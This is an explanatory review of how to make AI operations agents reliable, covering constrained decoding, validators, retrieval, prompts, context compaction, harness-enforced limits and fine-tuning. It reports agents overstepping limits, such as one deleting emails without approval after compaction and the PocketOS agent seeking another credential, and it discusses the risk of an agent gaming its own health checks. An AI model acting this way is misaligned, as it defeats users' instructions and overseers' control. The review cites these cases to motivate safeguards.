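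Nguyen and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about masking, partly through a short proof. Suppose the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, only the final answer is masked, and the schema allows the correct answer. Masking then divides the correct answer's probability by the *Z* of every step. Each *Z* is at most 1, so the probability can't fall. In the four-action example, banning deletion raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.30 to 0.60 if restarting is right. The proof doesn't apply if deletion is right, because the schema then excludes the correct answer and its probability falls to zero.

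The proof also doesn't cover masking that starts while the model is still reasoning, because the masking may then change the reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the model wrote its reasoning inside the enforced format, so the 1.6-point loss doesn't contradict the proof.

Nguyen and colleagues gave ten open models arithmetic problems and letter puzzles. When the prompt and expected format were held constant, masking matched or improved accuracy. Rules about the content of the answer usually helped more than rules about its format. In one puzzle, for example, the model had to join the last letters of four names. It correctly listed o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". With a rule requiring exactly four letters, it wrote "oyaa". Rules of this kind raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points.

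Some of their gains are larger than an operator should expect, because they counted every output outside the exact format as wrong. Enforcing JSON with a numerical answer raised Gemma2-9B's score on school mathematics from 0% to 86.7%, mainly because only 0.2% of its unrestricted outputs could be read as JSON. They also counted correct JSON as wrong if it was inside Markdown code marks, which many harnesses would strip. Lee and colleagues instead searched badly formatted outputs for an answer, so masking did not raise scores just by correcting the format. The more relevant scoring for an operator is the one that treats malformed replies as the operator's harness does.

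The least favourable results are from *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), which tested three models on 1,000 simple problems each. The models had 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Enforcing a JSON schema with room only for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were both valid and correct barely changed (12.0% and 11.0%), while the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Valid but wrong outputs are more dangerous in operations than malformed ones, because a harness rejects a malformed call but runs a valid one.

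Ray found a larger drop when a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar tool calls. All the calls were valid with and without enforcement, but enforcement reduced the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the failures were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

Ray's explanation is that small models have too little capacity to solve a problem and satisfy a schema at once. This can't fully explain the calendar result. The proof above shows that masking could not have made correct calls less common if the software had allowed every correct call and nothing else had changed. The software may have enforced something narrower than the schema, such as a fixed order of fields, or the two tests may have differed in some other way. Ray also found that the accuracy of one model, SmolLM2, changed between the serving programs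 vLLM and SGLang, which also points to the software.

The papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Nguyen and colleagues confirm that many open models do worse when they reason inside JSON, and they also attribute this mainly to the prompt. Ray's answer-only schema left no room for reasoning. The papers disagree about what masking itself does, and much of that disagreement comes from differences in scoring, model size and serving software. None of them tested the largest commercial models or commands on a live system. An operator would learn more by running a few hundred recorded tool calls with and without enforcement and counting the calls that are valid but wrong.

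### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

All three papers recommend letting the model work out its answer in free text and applying the format later. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In the first, one call produced a free-text answer and a second call converted it. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points across all 72. In the second, the model used a built-in thinking phase before its formatted answer. Accuracy improved in 43 comparisons and worsened in 11. The average gain was larger, at 9.2 points, but results on logic puzzles were mixed, with 13 comparisons better and 8 worse. The two-call method roughly doubles the number of tokens, which makes each step of an agent slower and more expensive.

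Nguyen and colleagues tested a version with less overhead, in which the model writes freely until it produces the token that would normally end its reply. The software then turns on the constraint, and the model writes only the final answer in JSON. This added fewer than 15 tokens. On school mathematics, eight of nine models scored higher with this method than with fully enforced JSON, by up to 12 points, and the other scored the same. On the four-name puzzle, however, Qwen3-8B scored 79.6% with its reasoning inside JSON and 76.4% with free reasoning first.

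Ray tested very small models on only 20 problems of each type. The models got 26.8% of answers right with an answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that included a field for reasoning, and 40.7% when they reasoned freely and the answer was formatted afterward. Ray also reports 91.5% for "delayed packaging" on the calendar task, but that result only reformatted answers from the earlier unrestricted run, so it is not separate evidence.

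The evidence for this remedy is fairly good, at least for open models on problems that need several steps of reasoning. Many agents already work this way, since they write some reasoning before a tool call and the harness can leave the reasoning free and constrain the call. The final step can still introduce a copying error, as it did with "oya". A harness could check that any volume named in a tool call also appears in the reasoning. This would catch a miscopied name, but it would miss a case where the model had reasoned its way to deleting the wrong directory, because the call and the reasoning would match.

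### Distorted probabilities

Masking checks only the next token, so it can favour a command that the model would rarely have completed validly. Suppose the model starts a command with `scale` 60% of the time and `restart` 40%, and the schema allows both. Without masking, only 10% of the model's continuations after `scale` are valid, because it nearly always adds an option that the schema forbids, compared with 90% after `restart`.

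| | `scale` | `restart` |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of starting this way | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of continuations that are valid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability of a complete valid command | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Share of the model's valid commands | 14% | 86% |
| Share with token-by-token masking | 60% | 40% |

With masking, 40% of commands are restarts, compared with 86% if the software let the model write freely and discarded invalid commands. The share is lower because the mask allows `scale` at the start and then forces an ending to which the model gave a low probability.

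*Grammar-aligned decoding* tries to give each complete output *x* a probability proportional to the model's original probability *p*(*x*) if the grammar accepts *x*, and zero otherwise. Calculating this exactly is impractical because it requires the total probability of all valid outputs, so existing methods approximate the distribution by generating and reweighting several candidates. According to Lee and colleagues, better decoding can recover only a small part of the accuracy lost to format requirements, because most of the loss occurs before the decoder masks any tokens.

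Distortion is consistent with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues. In the example, masking still raises the chance of a valid restart from 0.36 to 0.40, though the gain is much smaller than it could be.

*Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit et al., 2026) compared several decoders on 1,034 database questions. With Llama-3.2-3B, 46.3% of unrestricted queries returned the right result. SynCode, a masking program, scored 39.6%. GenLM, which reweights several candidates, scored 49.4% but took about twice as long as SynCode. GenLM's lead over SynCode can't be attributed to distortion alone, because distortion by itself can't push accuracy below the unrestricted level. A grammar that excluded some correct queries, or a difference in settings, would better explain SynCode's low score. Engineers should therefore check a grammar against commands that are known to work before enforcing it.

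### Outputs cut off by a length limit

Masking guarantees that the text so far could still become a valid output, but not that the model will finish it. Most services limit the number of tokens in a reply, and a model can keep opening lists and objects that the mask allows until it reaches the limit with several brackets still open.

Collura and colleagues tested four masking programs with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 JSON tasks, with a limit of 120 tokens. The programs produced readable JSON in 88 to 96% of cases. Raising the limit to as much as 4,096 tokens could make all the outputs readable, but it hardly increased the share that fitted the required schema.

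Before generation, the paper's own decoder calculates how many tokens it would need to complete the output from each state of the automaton. It then discards any token that would leave too few to finish. With each of three models, all its outputs were readable and fitted the schema. It took about 4 seconds per output with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 1.6 to 3.5 seconds for the masking programs. For SQL, the advance calculation took 3 hours and 40 minutes, though engineers can reuse the result for every query in the same language.

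When a command that changes a system is cut off at the length limit, leaving the output invalid can be safer than forcing it to be valid. A harness rejects JSON with a missing brace and can retry with a higher limit. A decoder that forces valid output within the limit might instead close a file path early, shortening `/backups/active/2024-01` to `/backups/active`. A delete call with that path would fit the schema but remove far more than the model was going to request. Plain shell commands carry this risk even without such a decoder, because a shortened path is often still valid. Harnesses should refuse to run any command from a reply that reached its length limit.

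### Checking a finished output and trying again

A harness can also let the model write freely, check the output with a separate program called a *validator*, and send any error message back so the model can try again. This works with models behind a hosted API, where the choice of constraints is often limited. Of the four commercial models Lee and colleagues tested, only the two from OpenAI could enforce formats other than JSON.

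Cheang and colleagues at AWS used this method for a log search language. They asked six models to write queries for ten tasks, 100 times each, and checked every query against a grammar. If a query failed, the model tried again, up to five attempts in total. The share of queries that ran without an error rose significantly on eight of the ten tasks. A query that ran but answered the wrong question still counted as a success.

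Many operations languages have no suitable grammar, so the researchers had an agent learn one from about 41,000 logged queries. In tests, the best version almost never rejected a valid query but caught only about 56% of invalid ones. A grammar that wrongly rejects valid commands does more damage when used for masking than for validation. Under masking, the model silently writes something else, whereas a validator logs the rejected command, so an engineer can find it.

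*Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Terraform, a tool that creates servers, networks and databases from written descriptions. GPT-5 passed 12.5% of tasks with only a few examples in its prompt, and 35.8% when it also received validator messages and could try again. But with the same additions, CodeLlama 7B fell from 2.4% to 0.5%, perhaps because it couldn't use the messages.

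Their full system combines constrained decoding, validators, trial deployments and several cooperating models. They report that GPT-5 passed 74.0% of tasks with all the parts, 64.9% without constrained decoding and 56.9% without trial deployments. If correct, these figures would mean that constrained decoding and trial deployments each catch errors the other misses. However, they describe the full system's results as "placeholder values" in the caption of their main table, and they use the same 74.0% as the baseline for comparing the parts, so the figures are too doubtful to guide a choice between methods.

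The time spent on retries depends on how often the model makes formatting errors. In the JSON test by Collura and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B produced readable output about 64% of the time without help. Generating ten outputs and keeping the readable ones raised this to 92% but took 17 seconds. XGrammar, one of the masking programs, reached 93% in under 2 seconds. The 8% of tasks that still failed had no readable output in ten attempts. Random failures would have left almost no such tasks, so some of the failures recurred on the same tasks. Retries would be infrequent and add little time for a model that rarely breaks the format, or one that engineers have trained on valid configuration files.

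A validator can check the whole output and query the live system. Terraform's `validate` command finds references to resources that the files never define, and a trial deployment can show that a region doesn't offer the requested type of server. A grammar for the Terraform language can't reveal either problem on its own. But the check must not carry out the action. An agent can safely rewrite a configuration file five times before anyone applies it, but it can't test a deletion in production by trial and error.

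## Prompts, context and division of work

A valid command can still be wrong if the agent's context doesn't make clear what the operator wants or what the system contains. Engineers can improve the context by writing a more precise request and supplying documents and current data. Some also split a task among several model calls so each call handles less.

### A bounded request

Someone who types "clean up the disk" leaves the agent to decide which disk to clean, which files to remove and when to stop. A prompt for an operations agent should settle which environment it works in, what it may change, what evidence it needs before a change, and when it must stop and ask. Here is a bounded version of the same request:

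```
1. Bring disk use on volume app-logs-01 in staging below 80%.
2. You may delete files in /var/log/app/ that are over 14 days
   old. Change nothing else.
3. First list those files with their dates and sizes, and check
   that no running program has them open.
4. List them again just before deleting. If anything has changed,
   start again from step 3.
5. If this won't free enough space, or you can't tell what a file
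   is for, delete nothing and report what you found.
```

| Line | Error it addresses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong facts, such as confusing staging with production |
| 2 | Wrong scope |
| 3 | Wrong facts about what the files are and whether a program needs them |
| 4 | Stale evidence |
| 5 | Guessing in order to finish the task |

Without line 5, the agent can only complete the task by deleting something. None of the lines addresses invalid syntax, which the shell usually reports anyway. The check for open files matters because, on Linux, deleting a log file doesn't free its space while a program still has the file open. An agent that sees no improvement might then delete something else.

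This request would not help if the alert concerned the backup volume in He and Yu's scenario. The prompt would then need to explain a local term, for example "`/backups/active/` holds the copies we restore from". *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) offers some support for being this specific. It analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that the prompts least affected by changes of style tended to contain specialist terms and explicit instructions to act. This is a correlation, so adding them to a poor prompt may not make it less sensitive to style.

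Operators also have to check whether the agent follows the request. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that managed cloud systems in production at MontyCloud. The agents completed their tasks, but the existing tests missed cases where they did not follow policy or the expected checks. The researchers suggest measuring, among other things, whether a diagnostic step came before each action. For the disk request, that means checking that the agent listed the files before every deletion.

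### Runbooks and live state

An operator can't put every relevant fact in a request. *Grounding* means having the agent work from documents and current data instead of relying on what the model learned in training. A *runbook* is a written procedure for a known problem, and reports of past incidents show how engineers fixed earlier ones. Neither reliably shows which storage volumes exist today, so the agent should get their names and sizes by querying the live system.

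To find the right document, most systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Software divides the documents into passages, and a model converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an alert arrives, the software converts it in the same way and compares it with every passage, often using

similarity(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* and *b* are the two embeddings. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction. The software then adds the few most similar passages to the agent's context.

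*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) describes a working system of this kind for support tickets. The prompt requires the agent to consult the runbook first, and the software supplies five passages. The agent posts its first comment after a median of 36 seconds, at an average cost of 1.2 cents per incident.

Retrieval can miss something the agent needs. In one case in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026), a model found only 50% of the known signs of an intrusion when given three passages, and all of them when given seven. In another, raising the prompt limit from 20,000 to 60,000 characters raised the share found from 27% to 98%. A query that returned only the top ten results omitted the eleventh of the attackers' servers without any warning. Such an omission can't be detected from the model's context alone, so harnesses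 should mark any list they shorten.

Retrieval can also return a passage that looks relevant but isn't. For example, a service might slow down because of a bad configuration one week and a full disk the next, with almost identical alerts. In *SREGym* (2026), a set of simulated faults on live test systems, adding irrelevant noise lowered the rate of correct diagnoses for every combination of agent and model.

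SDO, the system Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, chooses playbooks by checking the live system rather than by matching similar wording. After resolving each incident, it writes a playbook and a *detector*, a short program that checks the live system for that fault. One detector checks whether any service refers to a configuration object that doesn't exist. If it finds one, it returns the matching playbook with the names of the affected service and the missing object. The playbook therefore matches a condition that is present now, but it may still be wrong for an incident with several causes.

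Stale documents are harder to catch because they can be exactly on topic. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that systems retrieving from outdated or incomplete documentation get worse silently. It proposes comparing the agent's document-based answer with what a person eventually did to resolve the ticket, since a difference may reveal a gap in the documentation. The support system described above also suggests runbook edits whenever a ticket closes.

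Finally, an agent can cite a real document that doesn't support its claim. Suppose an agent justifies deleting `/backups/active/` by quoting a runbook: "backups over 30 days old may be removed". The citation would pass a harness's checks that the document exists and contains the quoted sentence. Someone still has to run a query to confirm that the files are over 30 days old, and establish that the rule covers this directory.

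### Diagnosis with and without added context

In *TriCalRAG*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) gave models short extracts from system logs and asked whether each showed a fault. Each run used 600 extracts, half of which showed a fault. The model received the extract alone, the extract with two fixed examples, or the extract with the three most similar past cases and their correct answers.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of reported faults that were real (precision) with the share of real faults that the model reported (recall):

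F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The results for Claude Haiku 4.5, from a single run without the fixed examples, were:

| Source of the logs | F1 without past cases | F1 with past cases |
|---|---|---|
| BGL (supercomputer) | 0.704 | 0.938 |
| Thunderbird (computing cluster) | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| HDFS (file system) | 0.261 | 0.342 |
| OpenStack (cloud software) | 0.216 | 0.337 |

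A program that always answered "fault" would have an F1 of 0.667, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The model's scores of about 0.7 without past cases are therefore poor, and even with past cases it did worse than that program on HDFS and OpenStack. The low HDFS score is partly due to the test itself, because the five-line extracts can split up the evidence for a single fault.

The gains on BGL and Thunderbird are large, but they may partly come from copying. Patel and colleagues excluded each extract from its own search results, but acknowledge that near-duplicates could remain. Logs are repetitive, so a retrieved case may have been almost identical to the question and have included the answer. Patel and colleagues also scored only whether the model spotted a fault, not the explanation of the cause that it wrote each time.

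In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well models explain the causes of incidents. They collected 950 incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, removed sentences that gave away the answer, and asked models for the cause and the remedy. Giving GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 five similar past incidents consistently but modestly brought their stated causes closer in meaning to the engineers'. The gains for remedies were more consistent. But a score based on matching phrases fell to zero for GPT-4.1's causes on Google Cloud and GitHub. Tran and colleagues warn that an answer can closely resemble the correct text and still name the wrong cause, so none of these scores measures how many diagnoses were right.

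In a test on 11 running open-source applications, SDO's accumulated playbooks and detectors cut the time to resolve recurring faults by 52%, including faults that came back with different symptoms. The researchers created the recurring faults by varying the benchmark's original ones, so the result is little evidence of how SDO would handle new kinds of fault. Overall, the evidence for adding past incidents is strongest where a similar fault has happened before. *TSG Suggester* (2026) notes that a large share of incidents are similar to earlier ones.

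### Examples and wording

Fixed examples in a prompt can show the model what a good answer looks like, but they can also bias it. With the two fixed examples, both of the main models that Patel and colleagues tested reported too few faults on HDFS and OpenStack. In the worst case, the model reported a fault in only 1.6% of extracts, although half had one. If every example in an operations prompt ends in a restart, the model could be similarly biased towards restarting, so the prompt should also include examples where the right answer is to do nothing or to ask.

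Small changes in wording can also affect how well a model performs. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, in which the best and worst prompts were 45 percentage points apart. Newer models score higher on average but are still sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that small changes to the prompt reduced accuracy about as much in commercial frontier models as in open-weight ones. Changes to the surface form of the text did the most harm, while rewording by another model did comparatively little.

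How much rewording the instructions affects an agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that it made little difference to most frontier models on τ-bench, where the agent has a narrow set of valid actions. On GAIA, a more open-ended test, rewording caused pronounced drops for several models. The paper's explanation is that a narrow set of actions limits the damage from a misreading. If so, an agent limited to a short list of tested operations would also be less sensitive to wording than one with a free shell, though the study didn't test this directly.

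The most extreme recent result comes from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) had it either approve actions or escalate them. The model wrongly approved 1.2% of dangerous actions with one wording of the prompt, but all of them with two neutral rewordings. The 1.2% figure was low because the model escalated almost everything with that wording, including safe actions. Its ability to tell safe actions from dangerous ones stayed close to chance throughout. Anyone using a model as a check should therefore test several wordings and include safe actions as well as dangerous ones.

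Sometimes a few extra words in the prompt fix a specific error. In the security study, GPT-4 named a computer's account when the question asked for a user. Adding "not machine accounts ending in $" solved the problem.

### Splitting an incident among several agents

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) tests whether splitting diagnosis, planning and risk assessment among separate agents works better than asking for all three in one long prompt. Each "agent" here is a single model call with its own prompt, without the tools or loop of the agents described so far. The first call diagnoses the fault, the second turns the diagnosis into a plan, and the third assesses the plan's risks. An ordinary program then combines their answers into a report.

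Drammeh reports 348 trials, 116 in each of three groups. One group was a simulated human baseline with estimated timings, so only 232 trials involved a model. All of them used the same incident, a login service that began failing after an update, and the same model, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), at a temperature of 0.7.

An automatic score called Decision Quality (DQ) rated the answers:

DQ = 0.4*V* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*R*

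*V* is the share of recommended actions that are technically possible. *S* measures how specific the actions are by searching for patterns such as version numbers, commands and service names. *R* measures how many words they share with a reference answer.

| | One call | Three calls |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions (*V*) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Specificity (*S*) | 0.007 | 0.557 |
| Correctness (*R*) | 0.003 | 0.417 |
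| Overall (DQ) | 0.403 | 0.692 |
| Runs scoring above 0.5 | 2 of 115 | 116 of 116 |

The paper presents these results as an 80-fold gain in specificity, a 140-fold gain in correctness and "zero quality variance", and concludes that such a system is ready for production. The multiples are large mainly because the single call scored close to zero. The overall score rose by 72%, and both groups automatically got 0.4 of that score because every action counted as possible.

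The two groups also had different instructions. The planning prompt included a request for version numbers, which raise the score, and the single prompt didn't. The reference answer was to return the service to version 2.3.0 and verify the database connection pool. Version 2.3.0 appears in the printed risk prompt as the last stable version, but not in the printed single or planning prompts. The sample plan includes it anyway, so part of the context may be missing from the paper. Either way, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the work.

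*R* is a weak measure of correctness because it only counts shared words. The sample plan's command to roll back the service shares four of the reference answer's nine words and so scores 0.5, which on the scale means addressing "symptom, not cause". An instruction *not* to roll back the service would share the same four words and get the same score.

The lack of variance is also less impressive than it sounds, because the score has only a few levels and different answers can easily get the same result. For example, three actions with specificity scores of 1, 0.67 and 0 average 0.557. Even so, it would be surprising for a small model at temperature 0.7 to get exactly the same scores 116 times. Fixed text in the program that combines the answers would produce the same pattern, so it is worth checking Drammeh's published code before relying on this result. If the runs were real and independent,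 116 successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 2.5% on this incident, and they would not measure the failure rate on other incidents.

Drammeh acknowledges that the study used a single incident and a small model and had no expert ratings, and plans further tests. A fair test would give both groups the same facts and instructions, cover many kinds of incident, and have engineers rate the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

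Splitting the work can also pass errors from one step to the next. The planner in this study received the diagnosis as a given, and the printed prompt included none of the measurements behind it, so the planner had little chance of noticing a wrong diagnosis. SDO divides the work for a better reason. One agent writes the health checks during deployment and another repairs faults later, so the repairing agent can't declare success by changing the definition of "healthy". Each agent has its own job, unlike in setups where several models judge the same proposal.

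### Instructions lost in long sessions

To condense a long session, a harness usually has a model write a summary and then replaces the history with it. This step is called *compaction*. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems often compact well before the context is full, because models tend to get worse as it grows.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and adds "Don't act until I tell you to". The agent complies at first, but after the harness condenses the session and the user asks it to continue, the agent deletes 10 emails without approval.

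Summaries seem especially likely to lose instructions of this kind. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real coding sessions and found that compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, six times more often than descriptions of what to build. In the disk request, a summary would be more likely to keep "below 80%" than "change nothing else". Even without compaction, models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation gets longer, according to work by Gamage cited in *Governance Decay* (2026).

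A harness can reduce the loss by keeping the original request outside the summary. *RECAP* (2026) does this and also prompts the model to include constraints and remaining steps in the summary. But a restriction that the user adds halfway through a session survives only if the summary includes it. *Lost in Context Compaction* therefore proposes extracting such restrictions and storing them separately. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult did not consistently beat ordinary summaries.

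### Moving rules into the harness

Even an instruction that stays in the context only makes some commands less likely, whereas masking sets their probability to zero. The reports collected by Zhong and colleagues include both ignored and lost instructions. If breaking a rule could destroy data, ordinary software should enforce it.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a production agent that finished handling an alert and wrote "task complete" in a file called `HEARTBEAT.md`. The agent treated the file as a place for notes, but the surrounding software used it as a control file. Any text in it triggered an instruction to send only a brief acknowledgement when nothing needed attention, so the agent's note in effect silenced the system. The operators responded by intercepting the model's attempts to write to such files and substituting a harmless placeholder, so the protection no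 longer depends on the model avoiding reserved file names.

These rules can move out of the prompt in a similar way:

| Written instruction | Enforced limit |
|---|---|
| Work only in staging | A credential that works only in staging |
| Don't change anything while diagnosing | An account that can only read |
| Delete only old logs | A tested operation that checks each file's location and age |
| Don't delete too much | A maximum number of files or gigabytes per run |
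| Check the current state first | An operation that reads the state again and stops if it has changed |
| Ask before a risky action | A harness that holds the action until someone approves it |

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds several such limits into a test in which agents look after a live application for about 90 minutes. Every action that changes the system passes through a separate policy layer, which checks the target, keeps the agent within the test's own resources and limits the actions in each session. The layer also records forbidden attempts, such as trying to read protected secrets, and a single attempt halves the agent's score for the run. A similar record could help operators, because a blocked attempt shows that an instruction failed even though it did no damage.

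Some instructions have to stay in the prompt because they require judgement. No program can enforce "delete only files that nobody needs" without knowing who needs them. The harness can still restrict deletions to old logs in one directory, which limits the damage from a bad choice.

Stating the enforced limits in the prompt also helps keep the agent from wasting steps on actions the harness will refuse. When the harness refuses one, the error message should give the reason. Akshathala and colleagues recommend "Insufficient IAM permissions for deleting EC2 instance" over "Operation Failed", because a clear message reduces repeated attempts. (IAM is Amazon's permission system, and an EC2 instance is a rented server.) A clear message may not be enough, though. The PocketOS agent reacted to a credential problem by searching for another token, so operators also need to keep more powerful credentials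 where the agent can't read them.

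## Fine-tuning a model on operational tasks

Engineers *fine-tune* a model by training it further on narrower tasks after its general training. This changes the model itself, whereas a prompt affects the model only while the prompt remains in the context. Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers inside the model, called *weights*, so that some outputs become more likely and others less likely. Unlike masking, it rarely makes an error impossible.

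### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate examples, each of which pairs a request with a good answer. Training reduces

loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*yₜ* | request, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

where *yₜ* is token number *t* of the good answer. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The loss compares text, not behavior. A correct configuration written in a different way therefore counts as an error, and a single wrong character that breaks the file may count for very little.

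*Reinforcement learning* (RL) scores outputs that the model writes itself. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same request, and a program or another model gives each answer *i* a reward *Rᵢ*. Its *advantage* is

*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The reward can come from a parser, a trial deployment or a command that runs in a disposable virtual machine. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that request, so engineers often train it by imitation first, until some of its answers succeed.

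### The Kubernetes manifest study

A Kubernetes *manifest* is a text file that describes which programs should run, how many copies of each, and how they connect. It is written in YAML, a format in which indentation matters. In *Context-Instrumental Data Distillation for Kubernetes Manifest Generation*, Kozachok, Bakaev and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes manifests and is small enough to run on a laptop, partly because some organisations are not allowed to send their configurations to an outside company.

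A larger model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, wrote the examples. Its prompt specified the type of resource, the security constraints and the Kubernetes version. The researchers kept only examples that passed four checks:

| Check | Errors it catches |
|---|---|
| YAML syntax | Bad indentation, explanations outside the YAML |
| Schema for Kubernetes 1.30.0 | Missing or unknown fields, wrong types |
| A few rules about links between resources | A network service that points to no program in the file |
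| Two security scanners | Violations of a small set of critical policies |

Removing duplicates left 1,710 examples, 200 of which were set aside for testing. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B was trained by imitation using *LoRA*, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an *adapter*. The final version took about five hours to train without a GPU.

| Training examples | Prompt and length limit | Manifests that passed all four checks |
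|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Standard, 512 tokens | 164 of 200 (82.0%) |
| 2,000 | Standard, 512 tokens | 157 of 200 (78.5%) |
| 1,000 | Strict, 768 tokens | 182 of 200 (91.0%) |
| 1,200 | Strict, 768 tokens | 183 of 200 (91.5%) |

The first and third rows use the same trained model. The nine-point gain came from a prompt that forbade explanations outside the YAML and from a higher length limit. The researchers changed both at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. In the run with 2,000 examples, 21 of the 43 failures were malformed YAML, which either change could help prevent.

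Kozachok and colleagues compared the model only with earlier runs of itself and did not test it before fine-tuning, so the study can't show whether the training helped. The drop with 2,000 examples was seven manifests, which could be chance, and the final round of training gained one manifest.

The score also doesn't show whether the manifests met the requests, because none of the four checks compares the two. A model that always returned the same valid manifest would score 100%. The outputs shared much of their wording with the reference answers, so this model wasn't doing that, but the checks would still pass a manifest that runs one copy of a program instead of three, or one that names a program image that doesn't exist. The researchers did not send the manifests to a Kubernetes server for a trial check, and the test requests came from the same artificial source as the training examples.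 They describe the result as a pilot, not as evidence about real production manifests.

### Rewards from Terraform's own checks

In *TerraFormer*, Jana, Davidson and colleagues (2026) include the missing comparison with an untuned model and also check whether the output meets the request. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to write Terraform files, first by imitating a large set of checked examples and then with RL. An output got a reward of 0 if it failed Terraform's `validate` command, and 0.5 if it passed `validate` but failed `plan`, which works out what Terraform would create. An output that passed both got 1 plus the share of request-specific rules it met, for a maximum of 2.

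They then tested each version on IaC-Eval, a set of 458 tasks written by people:

| Version | Passed the plan check | Also met the request | Passed the plan check but not the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, with three examples in the prompt | 42.6% | 15.5% | 27.1% |
| After imitation | 57.0% | 24.2% | 32.8% |
| After imitation and RL | 72.9% | 31.4% | 41.5% |

Training doubled the share of correct files, which is good evidence that it can help with a specialised language. But the share of files that passed the plan check without meeting the request (the last column, calculated from the other two) also rose, though some of those files may be acceptable alternatives that the test's rules didn't allow for. Among files that passed the plan check, 43% met the request both after imitation and after RL, so almost all of RL's benefit came from getting more files through the check.

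The trained model beat some larger ones, including GPT-4.1 (26.0% correct), but not Claude Sonnet 3.7 (35.4%) or DeepSeek-R1 (33.8%). All three date from the first half of 2025, so the study doesn't show that a tuned 14-billion-parameter model can match a current large one. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which covers Amazon's CloudFormation, also shows a gap between deployable files and correct ones. Jana and colleagues report that repeated human feedback in that work raised deployment success to 95.5%, but only 25.2% of the results met the user's request.

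### Learning what shell commands do

Shell commands are harder to check than configuration files because their effects depend on the machine they run on. *ShIOEnv* (Ragsdale and Boppana, 2025) introduces an environment that runs each command in a small virtual machine and records the printed output, the exit status and any changes to files or settings. It then restores the machine to its original state.

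The environment also reruns each command with some arguments removed to measure whether every argument affects the result. In `uname -a -s -r`, the last two options are redundant because `-a` already prints everything. Commands whose arguments all affect the result score highest. The researchers used this score to select training data and did not train a model with RL.

The trained models predict what a command would do and don't write commands. They are meant for decoy systems that imitate a real shell to deceive attackers. On 357 commands from the logs of such decoys, the best basic version predicted the full result exactly, apart from specific numbers and spacing, 45.7% of the time, compared with 24.7% for GPT-4.1 mini. Training on only the higher-scoring commands raised this to 48.2%. The choice of data mattered more than the amount, since 100,000 examples built from a grammar for each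 command gave better results than 500,000 built from randomly chosen arguments.

These predictions are wrong more than half the time, so an operator could not rely on them to decide whether a deletion is safe. The environment might be more useful for training agents that write commands, but only with a different reward, because the current one could give the command that deleted the backups a perfect score for having no wasted arguments. The machine also resets to the same state after every command, so an agent trained there would not practice on a system that other people are changing.

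### Training on incident diagnosis

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, used RL to train a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B, to plan the investigation of simulated cloud incidents. They trained it on 23 tasks and tested it on 63 others. The results varied greatly by type of task:

| Task | Number | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is wrong | 22 | 65.5% | 90.9% |
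| Locate the faulty component | 22 | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Identify the cause | 12 | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Repair the fault | 7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| All | 63 | 33.7% | 42.9% |

Most of the overall gain came from detection. The decline in locating faults amounts to one task in this table, but a similar decline, from 26.2% to 21.5%, appeared over five runs on 37 of the tasks. An operator who looked only at the overall score would miss it. Repair didn't improve because a separate, untrained model wrote the repair commands.

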